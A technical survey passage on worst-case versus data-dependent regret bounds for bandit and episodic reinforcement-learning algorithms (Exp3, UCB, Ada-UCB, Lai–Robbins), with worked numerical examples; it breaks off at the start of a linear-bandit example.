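# Worst-case and data-dependent regret bounds for exploration

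## Regret and the two kinds of guarantee

A learner that must act before it knows which action is best has an exploration problem. Each action produces an immediate result and some information, but the most informative action often gives a poor result. The simplest mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". It has K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and incurs that arm's loss, a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the losses of the other arms. The original motivation was medical. In 1933 William Thompson wrote about trials in which doctors choose each new patient's treatment based on how earlier patients fared.

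Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action. There are two kinds of upper bound on regret. A worst-case, or minimax, bound holds for every environment in a class and depends only on the size of the problem and the number of rounds. A data-dependent bound shrinks when the actual environment is easy in some measurable respect.

### Why seeing one outcome forces a trade-off

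*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, uses the running example of a news site that picks one headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. Suppose there are two headlines. Visitors click on A 10% of the time and on B 12% of the time, but the site knows neither figure. It shows each headline to ten visitors, and A gets one click while B gets none. B gets no clicks in ten showings about 28% of the time. If the site now always shows the headline with the higher click rate so far, it will never show B again, because B's rate stays at zero and A's stays above zero. Over the next million visitors, the site will get about 20,000 fewer clicks than if it had always shown B.

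If the site learned after each visit what the visitor would have done with either headline, B's record would improve even while the site was showing A, and the site would correct its mistake. This is called full feedback, and an investor has it because the day's prices show how every stock did, not only the one in the portfolio. The news site has bandit feedback, which means it sees only the outcome of the action it chose. The textbook notes that when losses come from fixed distributions, a learner with full feedback can keep its regret to the order of √(T log(KT)) by always choosing the action with the lowest average loss so far. With bandit feedback, the same rule can lose a constant amount per round forever. Some problems give feedback between these two. For example, a shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have bought it for less, but not whether they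 would have paid more.

### Regret, pseudo-regret and expected regret

Write ℓ_t(a) for the loss of arm a in round t, and a_t for the arm that the learner picks. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t) − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a).

Some authors use rewards instead of losses, setting the reward to one minus the loss. Regret subtracts the best arm's loss from the learner's to correct for difficulty, since a site with dull headlines gets few clicks whatever it does. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best arm. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word "regret" as too "charged with emotion".

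Both the losses and the learner's choices may be random, so R_T is a random number, and there are two ways to average it:

expected regret = E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t)] − E[min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a)]

pseudo-regret = E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t)] − min_a E[Σ_t ℓ_t(a)]

Pseudo-regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the arm whose expected total loss is lowest. Expected regret compares it with that of the arm whose actual total loss turns out to be lowest. For example, if two arms have independent losses that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner plays one round, either arm has expected loss 1/2, so pseudo-regret is zero. The lower of the two losses is 1 only when both are 1, which happens with probability 1/4. The best arm in hindsight therefore has an expected loss of 1/4, and expected regret is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

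Seldin (2025) works out the same example for K coins and T rounds in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Pseudo-regret stays at zero, while expected regret is about √(½ T ln K), or roughly 107 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. No learner could have avoided this regret, because the learner's single sequence is compared with the luckiest of K sequences.

Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, and it is the usual choice when losses come from fixed distributions. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) attribute this choice to chance fluctuations of order √T, which would otherwise hide a regret that grows only logarithmically. The coin example is an extreme case because all the arms tie. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), when one arm is best by a margin Δ, the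 difference between the two measures is at most of order (log K)/Δ, which does not grow with T.

### Stochastic and adversarial environments

In the stochastic regime the losses are independent draws, round after round, from fixed distributions that the learner does not know. Arm a has mean loss μ(a), and its gap Δ(a) is the amount by which μ(a) exceeds the mean of the best arm. If N_T(a) counts the rounds in which the learner picks arm a, then

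pseudo-regret = Σ_a Δ(a) · E[N_T(a)],

so the learner pays an arm's gap each time it picks that arm. Seldin uses this identity to put the trade-off into one line. Take two arms with gap Δ, divide the first εT rounds equally between them, and then commit to the one with the better record. Pseudo-regret is at most

½ΔεT + δ(ε)ΔT,

where δ(ε) is the probability that the worse arm has the better record. More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second, since δ(ε) is at most 2·exp(−εTΔ²/4).

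The adversarial regime does not assume that losses come from distributions. They may form any sequence within the known range, as if an adversary had picked them. Seldin gives the example of spam, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm, but in the protocol of *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) it must fix each round's losses before it knows the learner's random draw. The learner needs this randomness because an adversary can predict the next choice of a deterministic learner and assign a loss of 1 to that arm and 0 to the rest. The learner's total loss over T rounds is then T, while at least one of the K arms has a total loss of at most T/K.

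According to *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (2025), the optimal regret is logarithmic in T for stochastic losses with fixed gaps and of order √(KT) for adversarial losses.

An oblivious adversary chooses its losses without regard to what the learner does. An adaptive adversary may react to the learner's past actions, which makes regret much less meaningful. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an example in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Every arm has zero loss in the first round. If the learner picks arm 1 in that round, every arm has a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise, every arm's loss stays at 0. Over T rounds, a learner that starts with arm 1 loses T − 1, whereas it would have lost nothing by playing arm 2 throughout. Its regret is still zero, because all the arms have the same loss in each round.

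Policy regret fixes the definition by comparing the learner's loss with the loss it would have suffered if it had played the other arm from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. However, Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. If the adversary remembers only a bounded number of rounds, a learner that repeats each choice over a block of rounds gets policy regret of order T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same notion for multi-step games in which the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies. Most regret theory still uses the standard definition, which has its plain meaning against an oblivious adversary and remains informative when the learner's actions barely affect the best arm's total loss.

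### Four standard algorithms

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, assigns each arm the most favourable mean still plausible given the data and plays the arm with the best such value. The UCB1 version, stated for losses, subtracts √(3 ln t / (2N)) from an arm's average loss, where N is the number of times the arm has been played, so an arm left unplayed gradually becomes attractive again.

Thompson sampling starts from a prior distribution over the arms' mean losses and updates it after every observation. Each round, it draws one set of means from the current distribution and plays the arm with the lowest mean loss in that draw, so the chance of playing an arm equals the current probability that it is the best.

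In most rounds, epsilon-greedy plays the arm with the lowest average loss, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm uniformly at random. The random picks continue to provide data on every arm, but they select plainly bad arms as often as promising ones.

Exp3, an algorithm for the adversarial regime, chooses an arm at random each round, with probabilities that decrease exponentially in each arm's estimated total loss. To estimate that round's losses, it divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm and sets the other arms' estimates to zero, which makes the estimates correct on average.

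### Episodic reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, the current action does not affect later options. But when a doctor treats the same patient over several visits, each treatment changes the condition that the next one must address. Reinforcement learning usually models such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In the episodic version, the process restarts every H steps.

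Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, set up the model as follows. A policy π gives a probability for each action in each state. The value function V^π(s) is the expected loss from state s to the end of the episode under π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected loss if the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

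Q^π(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + E[V^π(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, and V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π picks in s. The learner chooses a policy π_t for episode t and sees only the losses on the path it actually takes. Its regret over T episodes is the expected sum of V^{π_t} at the starting state, minus the same sum for the best fixed policy. With one state and one step per episode, this is the bandit again, with K = A.

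The gap also carries over as Δ(s, a), the extra expected loss from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It can be as large as H. In the setting Li and colleagues study, the learner knows the transition probabilities, but in much of reinforcement learning it has to estimate those too.

Two differences in convention make regret bounds confusing to compare. Li and colleagues count T in episodes, so the learner takes HT steps. A bound of √(HSAT) in their notation becomes √(SAT) when T counts steps instead. They also count the same state at steps 3 and 4 as two states. Counting it once gives a smaller S and an extra factor of H elsewhere in the bound.

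### The guarantees as formulas

Let ν stand for an environment: a set of distributions in the stochastic regime, a sequence of losses in the adversarial one. Let R(ν) be a given learner's regret in ν after T rounds, averaged over any randomness, and 𝓔 the class of environments it might meet. A worst-case guarantee has the form

sup_{ν ∈ 𝓔} R(ν) ≤ f(K, T),

and a data-dependent guarantee the form

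R(ν) ≤ g(ν, K, T) for every ν in 𝓔.

Both inequalities hold for every environment in 𝓔, but f is a single number for the whole class, while g varies with the environment. The largest value of g over the class is therefore also a worst-case bound. The same learner must satisfy the inequality in every environment. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, since a learner that always plays arm 3 has no regret wherever arm 3 is best.

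*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* bounds the regret of Hedge, the full-feedback counterpart of Exp3, by 2√2 · √(U ln K), where U is a cap on the best arm's total loss. With no information about the environment, U has to be T, which gives a bound of about 4,290 for ten arms and a million rounds. If the best arm loses at most 100 in total, the bound is about 43. However, the theorem sets Hedge's learning rate from U, so the cap must be known in advance. Li and colleagues obtain bounds that scale with several such quantities for algorithms that don't need to know them in advance.

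Bounds called "data-dependent" can depend on quite different quantities. Some depend on gaps or variances, which are properties of the distribution. These quantities are defined only in the stochastic regime, and the learner can estimate them but never observes them.

Other quantities describe the losses that actually occurred, such as the best arm's total loss L* or how much the losses changed between rounds. A fair coin flip scored as 0 or 1 has variance 1/4, but if ten flips all come up 0, the realised losses do not vary. These quantities are also meaningful in the adversarial regime, and *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) reserves the term "data-dependent" for them. Under bandit feedback, the learner generally cannot compute them even after the last round, because it never saw the losses of the arms it did not choose.

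An environment can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. Two arms with constant losses of 0.8 and 0.9 have no variance and no change over time, but L* is 0.8T, so a bound in L* is barely better than one in T. Calling an environment benign is therefore informative only if one also states which quantity is small.

Finally, some bounds use only numbers that the learner can compute while it runs. One follows from the steps of Seldin's analysis of UCB1. Let w = √(3 ln t / (2N)) be the confidence width of the arm that UCB1 is about to play, and suppose that every arm's true mean lies within that arm's confidence width of its average. The chosen arm has the lowest optimistic estimate, which is no higher than the best arm's true mean. The chosen arm's own true mean is at most 2w above that estimate, so its gap is at most 2w. Adding up 2w over the rounds gives a running ceiling on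 the sum of the gaps of the arms played so far, without requiring knowledge of any gap. The ceiling is loose. For an arm with 1,000 tries by round 10,000, 2w is still about 0.24.

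## The worst-case bound and the environment that attains it

For a bandit with K arms and T rounds, the smallest possible worst-case regret bound is of order √(KT). Every learner has regret of at least that order in some environment, and some learners have regret of at most that order in every environment. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, credit the lower bound to a 1995 paper by Peter Auer and colleagues.

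### Why every learner can lose √(KT)

The proof uses arms that are identical except for one, which is slightly better, and the learner isn't told which one it is. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the full proof for rewards. The proof for losses is as follows.

In the base environment, each arm's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently in each round. In environment i, arm i's loss is 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ, and the other arms are unchanged.

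In the base environment, any learner makes T plays in total across the K arms, so it plays at least one arm, say arm i, at most T/K times on average.

Now put the same learner in environment i. Only arm i behaves differently, so only plays of arm i provide evidence of the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for the distribution that produced it against a rival. Between a fair coin and one that loses with probability 1/2 − Δ, it is

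−½ ln(1 − 4Δ²), which is at most (8/3)Δ² when Δ ≤ 1/4.

Evidence adds up over plays, so the divergence between the learner's full records in the two environments is at most (8/3)Δ² · T/K.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on behaviour. If the divergence between two environments is D, the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most √(D/2). Apply this to the fraction of rounds in which the learner plays arm i. In the base environment the mean fraction is at most 1/K, so in environment i it is at most

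1/K + Δ√(4T/(3K)).

Choosing Δ = ¼√(K/T) makes the second term about 0.29. With at least two arms and T ≥ K, the learner therefore plays arm i in at most 79% of the rounds, although arm i is now the best. Each of the other rounds costs Δ, so

pseudo-regret ≥ 0.21 · T · ¼√(K/T) > √(KT)/20.

The choice of Δ is a compromise, because a larger gap would let the learner find the better arm sooner, while a smaller one would reduce the regret from each mistake. Suppose a news site has a million visitors and ten headlines with click rates near 50%. If it shows each headline to 100,000 visitors, the standard error of each observed click rate is about 0.0016. The gap in the proof is about 0.0008, half the standard error.

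### An ordinary environment with a tiny gap

The hard environment consists of independent coin flips with fixed probabilities that do not depend on the learner's actions, so it belongs to the stochastic regime. The proof picks the better arm based on which one the learner neglects, but this is unnecessary. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* instead draws the better arm at random before the first round, and the expected regret is still of order √(KT). The regret is this large because the supremum over environments selects the gap that maximizes it for the given K and T.

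The gap in the worst-case environment is on the order of √(K/T), so it shrinks as the horizon T grows. With ten arms, √(K/T) is about 0.003 for a million rounds and 0.0003 for a hundred million. In any environment with a fixed gap, a good learner eventually has enough data to find the best arm, and UCB's regret, for example, then grows only logarithmically. The √(KT) curve therefore shows regret in a different environment at each horizon.

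The hard environment also has a single best arm. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) gives the minimax regret when m of the K arms tie for best. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

(K − m)/√(Km) · √T.

For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 2,850 when one arm is best, 710 when five tie for best and 105 when nine do. The √(KT) rate therefore depends on good arms being rare.

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show that an even more regular environment can be just as hard in the worst case. In their construction, all arms share one random number in each round. One arm's loss is lower than this number by Δ and another's by 2Δ, with losses clipped to stay between 0 and 1. The same arm is therefore best in every round, and the losses within a round differ by only about √(K/T). A learner with full feedback could find the best arm almost at once by comparing losses within a round, where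 the shared noise cancels. A learner with bandit feedback sees only one arm's loss per round and cannot cancel the noise, so its regret can still be of order √(KT).

### Exp3 and the matching upper bound

The analysis of Exp3 bounds how much more regret an adversary that can choose any sequence of losses can cause than losses generated by coin flips.

In round t, Exp3 picks arm a with probability

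p_t(a) = exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(b)),

where L̂(a) is the estimated total loss of arm a and the learning rate η controls how strongly past losses count. Dividing each observed loss by the arm's probability, a technique called importance weighting, keeps the estimates correct on average but makes them very noisy for arms that Exp3 seldom plays. For example, if Exp3 plays an arm with probability 0.05 and the arm's loss this round is 0.6, the estimate is 12 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise.

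The analysis follows the sum W_t = Σ_a exp(−η L̂_t(a)), which starts at K. Write ℓ̂_t(a) for the estimate in round t. One round multiplies W by Σ_a p_t(a) exp(−η ℓ̂_t(a)). Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the logarithm of this factor is at most

−η Σ_a p_t(a) ℓ̂_t(a) + (η²/2) Σ_a p_t(a) ℓ̂_t(a)².

The first sum equals the loss that the learner has just incurred. The second has mean Σ_a ℓ_t(a)², which is at most K. After T rounds, W_T is at least exp(−η L̂_T(a)) for every arm a, because it includes that term. Putting these facts together and averaging gives

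pseudo-regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The first term comes from starting without a preference among the arms, and the second comes from noise. With full feedback, the noise term would have 1 in place of K. Setting η = √(2 ln K/(KT)) balances the two terms and gives Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound of √(2KT ln K). If the learner does not know T in advance, a learning rate that decreases over time gives 2√(KT ln K).

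The proof assumes nothing about the losses except their range. Together, the upper and lower bounds imply that the worst-case regret against an oblivious adversary is at most a factor of order √(ln K) larger than against stationary coin flips.

Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed that factor in 2009 with an algorithm called INF. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, INF replaces the exponential weights with

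p(a) = (η(L̂(a) − C))^(−q), with q > 1,

where C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities fall more slowly than exponential ones as the estimated loss grows, so an arm with a poor record keeps more of its chance of selection. The resulting pseudo-regret is of order √(KT). This matches the lower bound, which leaves only the constant to improve.

These bounds are on average regret, and a single run of Exp3 can do much worse because its estimates are noisy. A variant called Exp3.P explores uniformly some of the time and deliberately biases its estimates. Given δ in advance, Exp3.P has regret at most 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor √(ln(1/δ)) in such a guarantee.

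### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

In an episodic Markov decision process with unknown transitions, the learner must explore states as well as actions. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called UCBVI, which extends the optimism of UCB to this setting. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of every action in every state from the transitions seen so far. It makes each estimate more favourable by a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate, and then follows the policy that looks best. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

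√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T,

where T counts steps and S counts each state once. If N is the number of episodes, then T = HN and the first term becomes H√(SAN). When T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H, the first term dominates and matches the known lower bound of order √(HSAT), apart from logarithms.

The best earlier bound, for the UCRL2 algorithm, was HS√(AT). Azar and colleagues improve the dependence on S by controlling the error in the expected value of the next state, which is one number for each state and action, instead of the errors in all S transition probabilities, as UCRL2 does. They improve the dependence on H by basing the bonus on the variance of the next state's value, where a simpler bonus assumes the value could vary by as much as H. Over an episode, these variances add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward, so the uncertainty grows with √H rather than H.

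With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the condition on T requires ten billion steps. The term H²S²A alone is ten million, and regret cannot exceed one per step, so the bound is uninformative for the first ten million steps, even without its constants.

### A worked example

With ten arms and a million rounds, the worst-case scale √(KT) is about 3,160. With constants included, the theorems above imply that the minimax regret is at least about 160 (the lower bound) and at most about 6,800 (the Exp3 upper bound).

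In the stochastic regime, UCB's regret is at most of order Σ log T/Δ, summed over the suboptimal arms. The table compares the scales when one arm is best and the other nine have the same gap. The two middle columns omit constants. The last column gives the exact regret from never playing the best arm.

| Gap of the nine worse arms | Σ log T/Δ | √(KT) | ΔT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 3,160 | 100,000 |
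| 0.04 | 3,110 | 3,160 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 12,400 | 3,160 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 124,000 | 3,160 | 1,000 |

The gap-based scale is smaller than the worst-case scale when the gap is above about 0.04. At a gap of 0.01, it exceeds even the regret from playing a wrong arm in every round. At 0.001, that regret is below √(KT), so the choice of arm hardly matters. The 0.04 threshold is only a rough guide because the omitted constants would change it.

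### What "too pessimistic" can mean

The complaint that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic covers three different problems, which call for different remedies.

The worst-case bound can be loose even when the algorithm does well. If UCB faces gaps of 0.1, its gap-based guarantee scales as less than half of √(KT), and the difference grows with T. An experiment budgeted from the worst-case bound would set aside too much, but the loose bound would not make the algorithm waste any rounds. A sharper analysis of the same algorithm would fix the problem.

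An algorithm tuned to the bound may explore too much. Lattimore (2018), in *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies*, warns that minimax-optimal methods "may be unreasonably conservative on easy problems". Exp3 shows how this can happen. In the analysis above, the logarithm of each round's factor is also at least −η times the learner's loss, because the logarithm is concave. If p is the probability that Exp3 gives the best arm after the last round, its pseudo-regret is therefore at least the average of

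(ln K − ln(1/p))/η.

In the worked example, the learning rate from the worst-case analysis is about 0.0007. If Exp3 has settled on the best arm by the end (p close to 1), its regret is about 3,400 or more, however large the gaps are. With gaps of 0.5, Σ log T/Δ is only about 250. A better analysis cannot reduce Exp3's regret, so the learner needs a different learning rate or a different algorithm.

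The bound may also rank algorithms or environments wrongly. MOSS, a variant of UCB, has a worst-case bound of order √(KT), whereas the usual bound for UCB has an extra factor of √(log T). Lattimore describes a problem on which MOSS does far worse than UCB. It has K³ rounds and Gaussian noise with variance 1. The second-best arm has a gap of 1/K, and the remaining suboptimal arms have a gap of 1. UCB's regret is of order K log K, while that of MOSS is at least of order K². With 1,000 arms, K log K is about 7,000 and K² is 1,000,000.

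MOSS fails here because it explores too little. It sets its confidence widths as if all K arms were plausible candidates for the best arm, but only two are. By the time it has enough data to separate those two, its widths are so small that it is quite likely to settle on the wrong one. Lattimore notes that the failure becomes extreme only with about 1,000 arms, and gives an algorithm, Ada-UCB, that keeps the √(KT) bound without this weakness.

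The bound depends only on an environment's size, so it can misrank environments by difficulty. Two decision processes with the same S, A and H have the same √(HSAT) bound, even if random actions solve one quickly and almost never solve the other.

### The case for the worst-case bound

A worst-case guarantee is useful mainly because it needs no model of the environment. Exp3's bound requires only that losses stay within a known range and that the adversary is oblivious, so it still holds for a site whose readers' tastes change during the year. UCB's logarithmic bound assumes fixed distributions, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB's regret can grow linearly on some deterministic sequences. They call Exp3 a safe choice when there is reason to doubt that the data are independent draws from fixed distributions.

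*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that a bound over a restricted class of environments is too pessimistic if the bad cases in the class are very rare, but too optimistic if the restriction does not quite hold in practice. A Bayesian analysis averages over a prior distribution, so its result depends on whether the prior is right.

A learner also cannot improve its worst-case guarantee for some arms without weakening it for others. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) proves that if a learner's worst-case regret against one arm is B, then its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order KT/B. Suppose the site in the worked example wants extra protection against doing worse than its current headline. Reducing its worst-case regret against that headline from 3,160 to 316 raises its worst-case regret against some other headline to about 31,600, ignoring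 constants. This rules out a better worst-case guarantee for every arm at once, but not lower regret in easy environments.

Regret is a weak standard when rewards drift, because it compares the learner with the best fixed action, which may be poor. Suppose the first 500,000 visitors would click only on headline A and the next 500,000 only on headline B. Showing either headline throughout loses 500,000 clicks. A learner that also loses 500,000 has zero regret, although switching once at the right time would have lost none.

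A stricter standard compares the learner with the best sequence of arms that switches at most J times. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Exp3.P achieves regret of order √(KTJ ln(KT/J)) against that sequence. For ten arms, a million rounds and ten switches, that is about 37,000, roughly twelve times the scale for a fixed arm.

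## Bounds that depend on the gaps between actions

A learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell an arm with gap Δ from the best arm, and each one adds Δ to its regret. The regret from that arm is therefore of order log(T)/Δ, where the logarithm comes from keeping the chance of a mistake small. Gap-based bounds make this argument rigorous for the stochastic regime.

### How UCB drops a bad arm

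Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof for Gaussian noise of variance 1 and gaps of at most 1. Stated for losses, their version of UCB subtracts from each arm's average loss the confidence width

w = √(2λ/N), with λ = ln(T²/δ),

where N is the number of times the learner has played the arm and δ is a confidence parameter between 0 and 1. In any one round, the chance that an arm's average is more than w too high is at most δ/T², and the same goes for more than w too low.

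If neither error occurs, the arm that UCB plays has a gap of at most 2w, by the same argument as for UCB1's running ceiling. UCB can therefore play an arm with gap Δ only while 2w ≥ Δ, which means while N ≤ 8λ/Δ². Allowing for the first play and the rare errors, the expected number of plays is at most 8λ/Δ² + 2. Each play costs Δ, so

pseudo-regret ≤ Σ_a (8λ/Δ(a) + 2Δ(a)),

summed over the arms with a positive gap. With a million rounds and δ close to 1, λ is about 27.6. An arm with a gap of 0.1 then gets at most about 22,100 plays, which cost 2,210. Halving the gap quadruples the number of plays and doubles the cost.

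*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that the proof for UCB relies on only one property of the algorithm, that an arm with many plays cannot be very bad, and derives the same bounds for any algorithm that has it. Successive Elimination also has this property. It plays the remaining arms in turn and discards an arm once its whole confidence interval is worse than another arm's. Both algorithms use the observed results to decide how long to explore. A learner that tries every arm a preset number of times and then commits to one has a regret bound of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), even if it chooses that number optimally for T and K.

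The gap-based bound goes to infinity as a gap shrinks to zero, although an arm with a tiny gap can do little damage. Splitting the arms at a threshold τ fixes this. The arms with gaps below τ cost at most τT between them, because there are only T rounds. Each of the others costs at most 8λ/τ + 2. Together,

pseudo-regret ≤ τT + 8Kλ/τ + 2K,

and τ = √(4Kλ/T) makes this 6√(KTλ) + 2K. The same algorithm, with no change to its settings, therefore also has a worst-case bound of order √(KT log T).

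### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that the logarithm is unavoidable, and they found the best constant in front of it. If the losses come from a standard one-parameter family, such as coin flips or Gaussians with a known variance, then

liminf R_T / ln T ≥ Σ_a Δ(a)/KL(a, ∗),

where R_T is now the pseudo-regret and KL(a, ∗) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of arm a's loss distribution from the best arm's. For Gaussians with variance 1 the divergence is Δ²/2, so each bad arm contributes 2/Δ. The leading term of the UCB bound above is 16 ln T/Δ, eight times as large.

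Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, prove a more general result by comparing two environments. For ordinary bandits, the argument runs as follows. The second environment differs from the first only in arm a, which is now slightly better than the old best arm. A good learner plays the old best arm most of the time in the first environment but not in the second. Let D be the divergence between the learner's full records in the two. The probabilities of the wrong behaviour in each then add up to at least ½e^(−D). Either mistake costs at least dT/2, where d is the smallest gap involved, so the two regrets R and R′ satisfy

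R + R′ ≥ (dT/4)·e^(−D), or equivalently D ≥ ln(dT/(4(R + R′))).

As in the proof of the √(KT) lower bound, only plays of arm a provide evidence, so D is close to E[N_T(a)] · KL(a, ∗). If R and R′ grow more slowly than any power of T, the right-hand side is ln T to leading order, so the learner must play arm a about ln T/KL(a, ∗) times.

That last step requires consistency, meaning that in every environment in the class, regret must grow more slowly than T^p for every p > 0. Without this condition, a learner that always plays arm 3 would contradict the theorem by having zero regret wherever arm 3 is best. Its regret in the second environment is proportional to T, so the logarithm on the right stays bounded and the argument gives no lower bound that grows with T. A learner whose regret grows as √T in some fixed environment is also inconsistent, so the theorem gives no lower bound on its regret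 in other environments.

An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if it attains the Lai–Robbins constant in every environment. "Instance optimality" is a looser name for the same aim of doing as well as possible in each environment separately.

### Taking the variance into account

The divergence depends on the variance of the rewards as well as the gap. For two similar distributions with variance σ², it is roughly Δ²/(2σ²). Consider two headlines with click rates of 10% and 12%. The divergence is about 0.002, so over a million visitors a consistent learner must show the worse headline about 6,900 times, losing about 139 clicks. The Gaussian formula with variance 1 gives 69,000 showings, because clicks at these rates have a variance of only about 0.1.

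The standard UCB width has to be safe for any losses between 0 and 1, whose variance can be as high as 1/4. UCB-V, an algorithm by Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári, estimates each arm's variance and narrows the width accordingly. *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards* (2023) uses its bound on the number of plays of a bad arm, which is of order

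(σ²/Δ² + 1/Δ) log T.

For a headline with a 1% click rate and a gap of 0.002, the factor in brackets is about 3,000. With σ² set to 1/4 and the second term left out, it would be 62,500. The second term accounts for rare outcomes that have not yet appeared in the data, and it limits the benefit of a very small variance.

If no arm's variance exceeds σ², the same threshold argument gives a worst-case bound of order √(σ²KT log T) + K log T. The 2023 paper refines this bound for UCB-V so that it depends on the best arm's mean μ through μ(1 − μ), the largest possible variance for a loss with that mean.

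### One algorithm for both standards

Asymptotic optimality does not limit how long the learner takes to reach the optimal rate, and Lattimore notes that policies with "outrageous burn-in time" can be asymptotically optimal. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, his algorithm Ada-UCB is asymptotically optimal, has worst-case regret of order √(KT), and never has regret more than a constant factor above the usual UCB bound.

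Ada-UCB's confidence width for arm a is √((2/N(a)) · log(T/M(a))), with a slightly enlarged logarithm and

M(a) = Σ_b min(N(a), √(N(a)N(b))).

If the learner has played every arm as often as arm a, M(a) is K·N(a). If it has played only one other arm that often and the rest very little, M(a) is closer to 2N(a). The width therefore depends on how many arms are still serious candidates for the best arm. MOSS uses K·N(a) throughout, which causes the weakness described earlier.

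In Lattimore's 2018 simulations, with up to 100 arms, UCB's regret was at most about three times that of Ada-UCB. Ada-UCB as stated requires T and the noise variance as inputs. In 2022 Aurélien Garivier and colleagues showed that KL-UCB-switch is both minimax and asymptotically optimal for losses between 0 and 1.

### Tiny gaps, near-ties and short horizons

As the worked example showed, the gap-based formula can exceed ΔT, the regret from playing a bad arm in every round. This always happens when the gap is below 1/√T. The formula is also discontinuous at zero, because an arm's contribution grows without limit as its gap shrinks but is nothing when the gap is exactly zero. Any gap-based bound is therefore best read as the smaller of the formula and ΔT.

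When several arms are nearly tied, this correction has to apply to groups of arms. Chen and colleagues point out that the gap-based bound depends on the harmonic mean of the gaps, which the smallest gaps dominate. Suppose one of ten arms is best, one has a gap of 0.0001 and eight have a gap of 0.5. Over a million rounds, Σ log T/Δ is about 138,000, almost all of it from the nearly tied arm, although playing that arm in every round would give a regret of only 100.

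Lattimore's bound for Ada-UCB avoids this by treating the best few arms as a group. It adds the group's average gap, counted once per round, to a separate term for each of the other arms, using the group size that minimizes the total. In this example, grouping the top two arms gives 50 for the pair and about 185 for the other eight, for a total of roughly 235 before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

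The Lai–Robbins constant can also be misleading at realistic horizons. Lattimore gives a version of the lower bound for finite T. If a learner's worst-case regret is B, the numerator for each bad arm is at most 2 ln(T/B) + 2 ln(Δ/8), instead of 2 ln T. For ten arms, a million rounds, gaps of 0.1 and B = √(KT), that numerator is about 2.7, compared with 27.6 in the asymptotic formula. The finite-time bound may itself be loose, but it allows regret at this horizon to be well below the asymptotic figure.

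Log T cannot in general be replaced by the logarithm of T divided by Σ 1/Δ², as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi had conjectured. Lattimore's counterexample has K arms and K² rounds, with a gap of 1/K for one arm and 1 for the other bad arms. The sum is then about K², so the conjecture would allow regret of order only K, which means a constant number of plays for a typical bad arm. If one of those arms were instead the best, a learner that tried it so few times would miss it too often, and its regret would be nearly of order K².

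### When a bad action is worth playing

In a structured bandit, unlike the bandits discussed so far, the arms' means are linked, so playing one arm can reveal something about the others. The simplest case is the linear bandit, in which each arm is a known vector and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector θ. (This literature and the examples below use rewards.) UCB can run without using this structure, but its regret then grows with the number of arms, which may be far larger than the number of coordinates of θ.

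Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with three arms in two dimensions. The true θ is (1, 0), ε is small and s is greater than 1.

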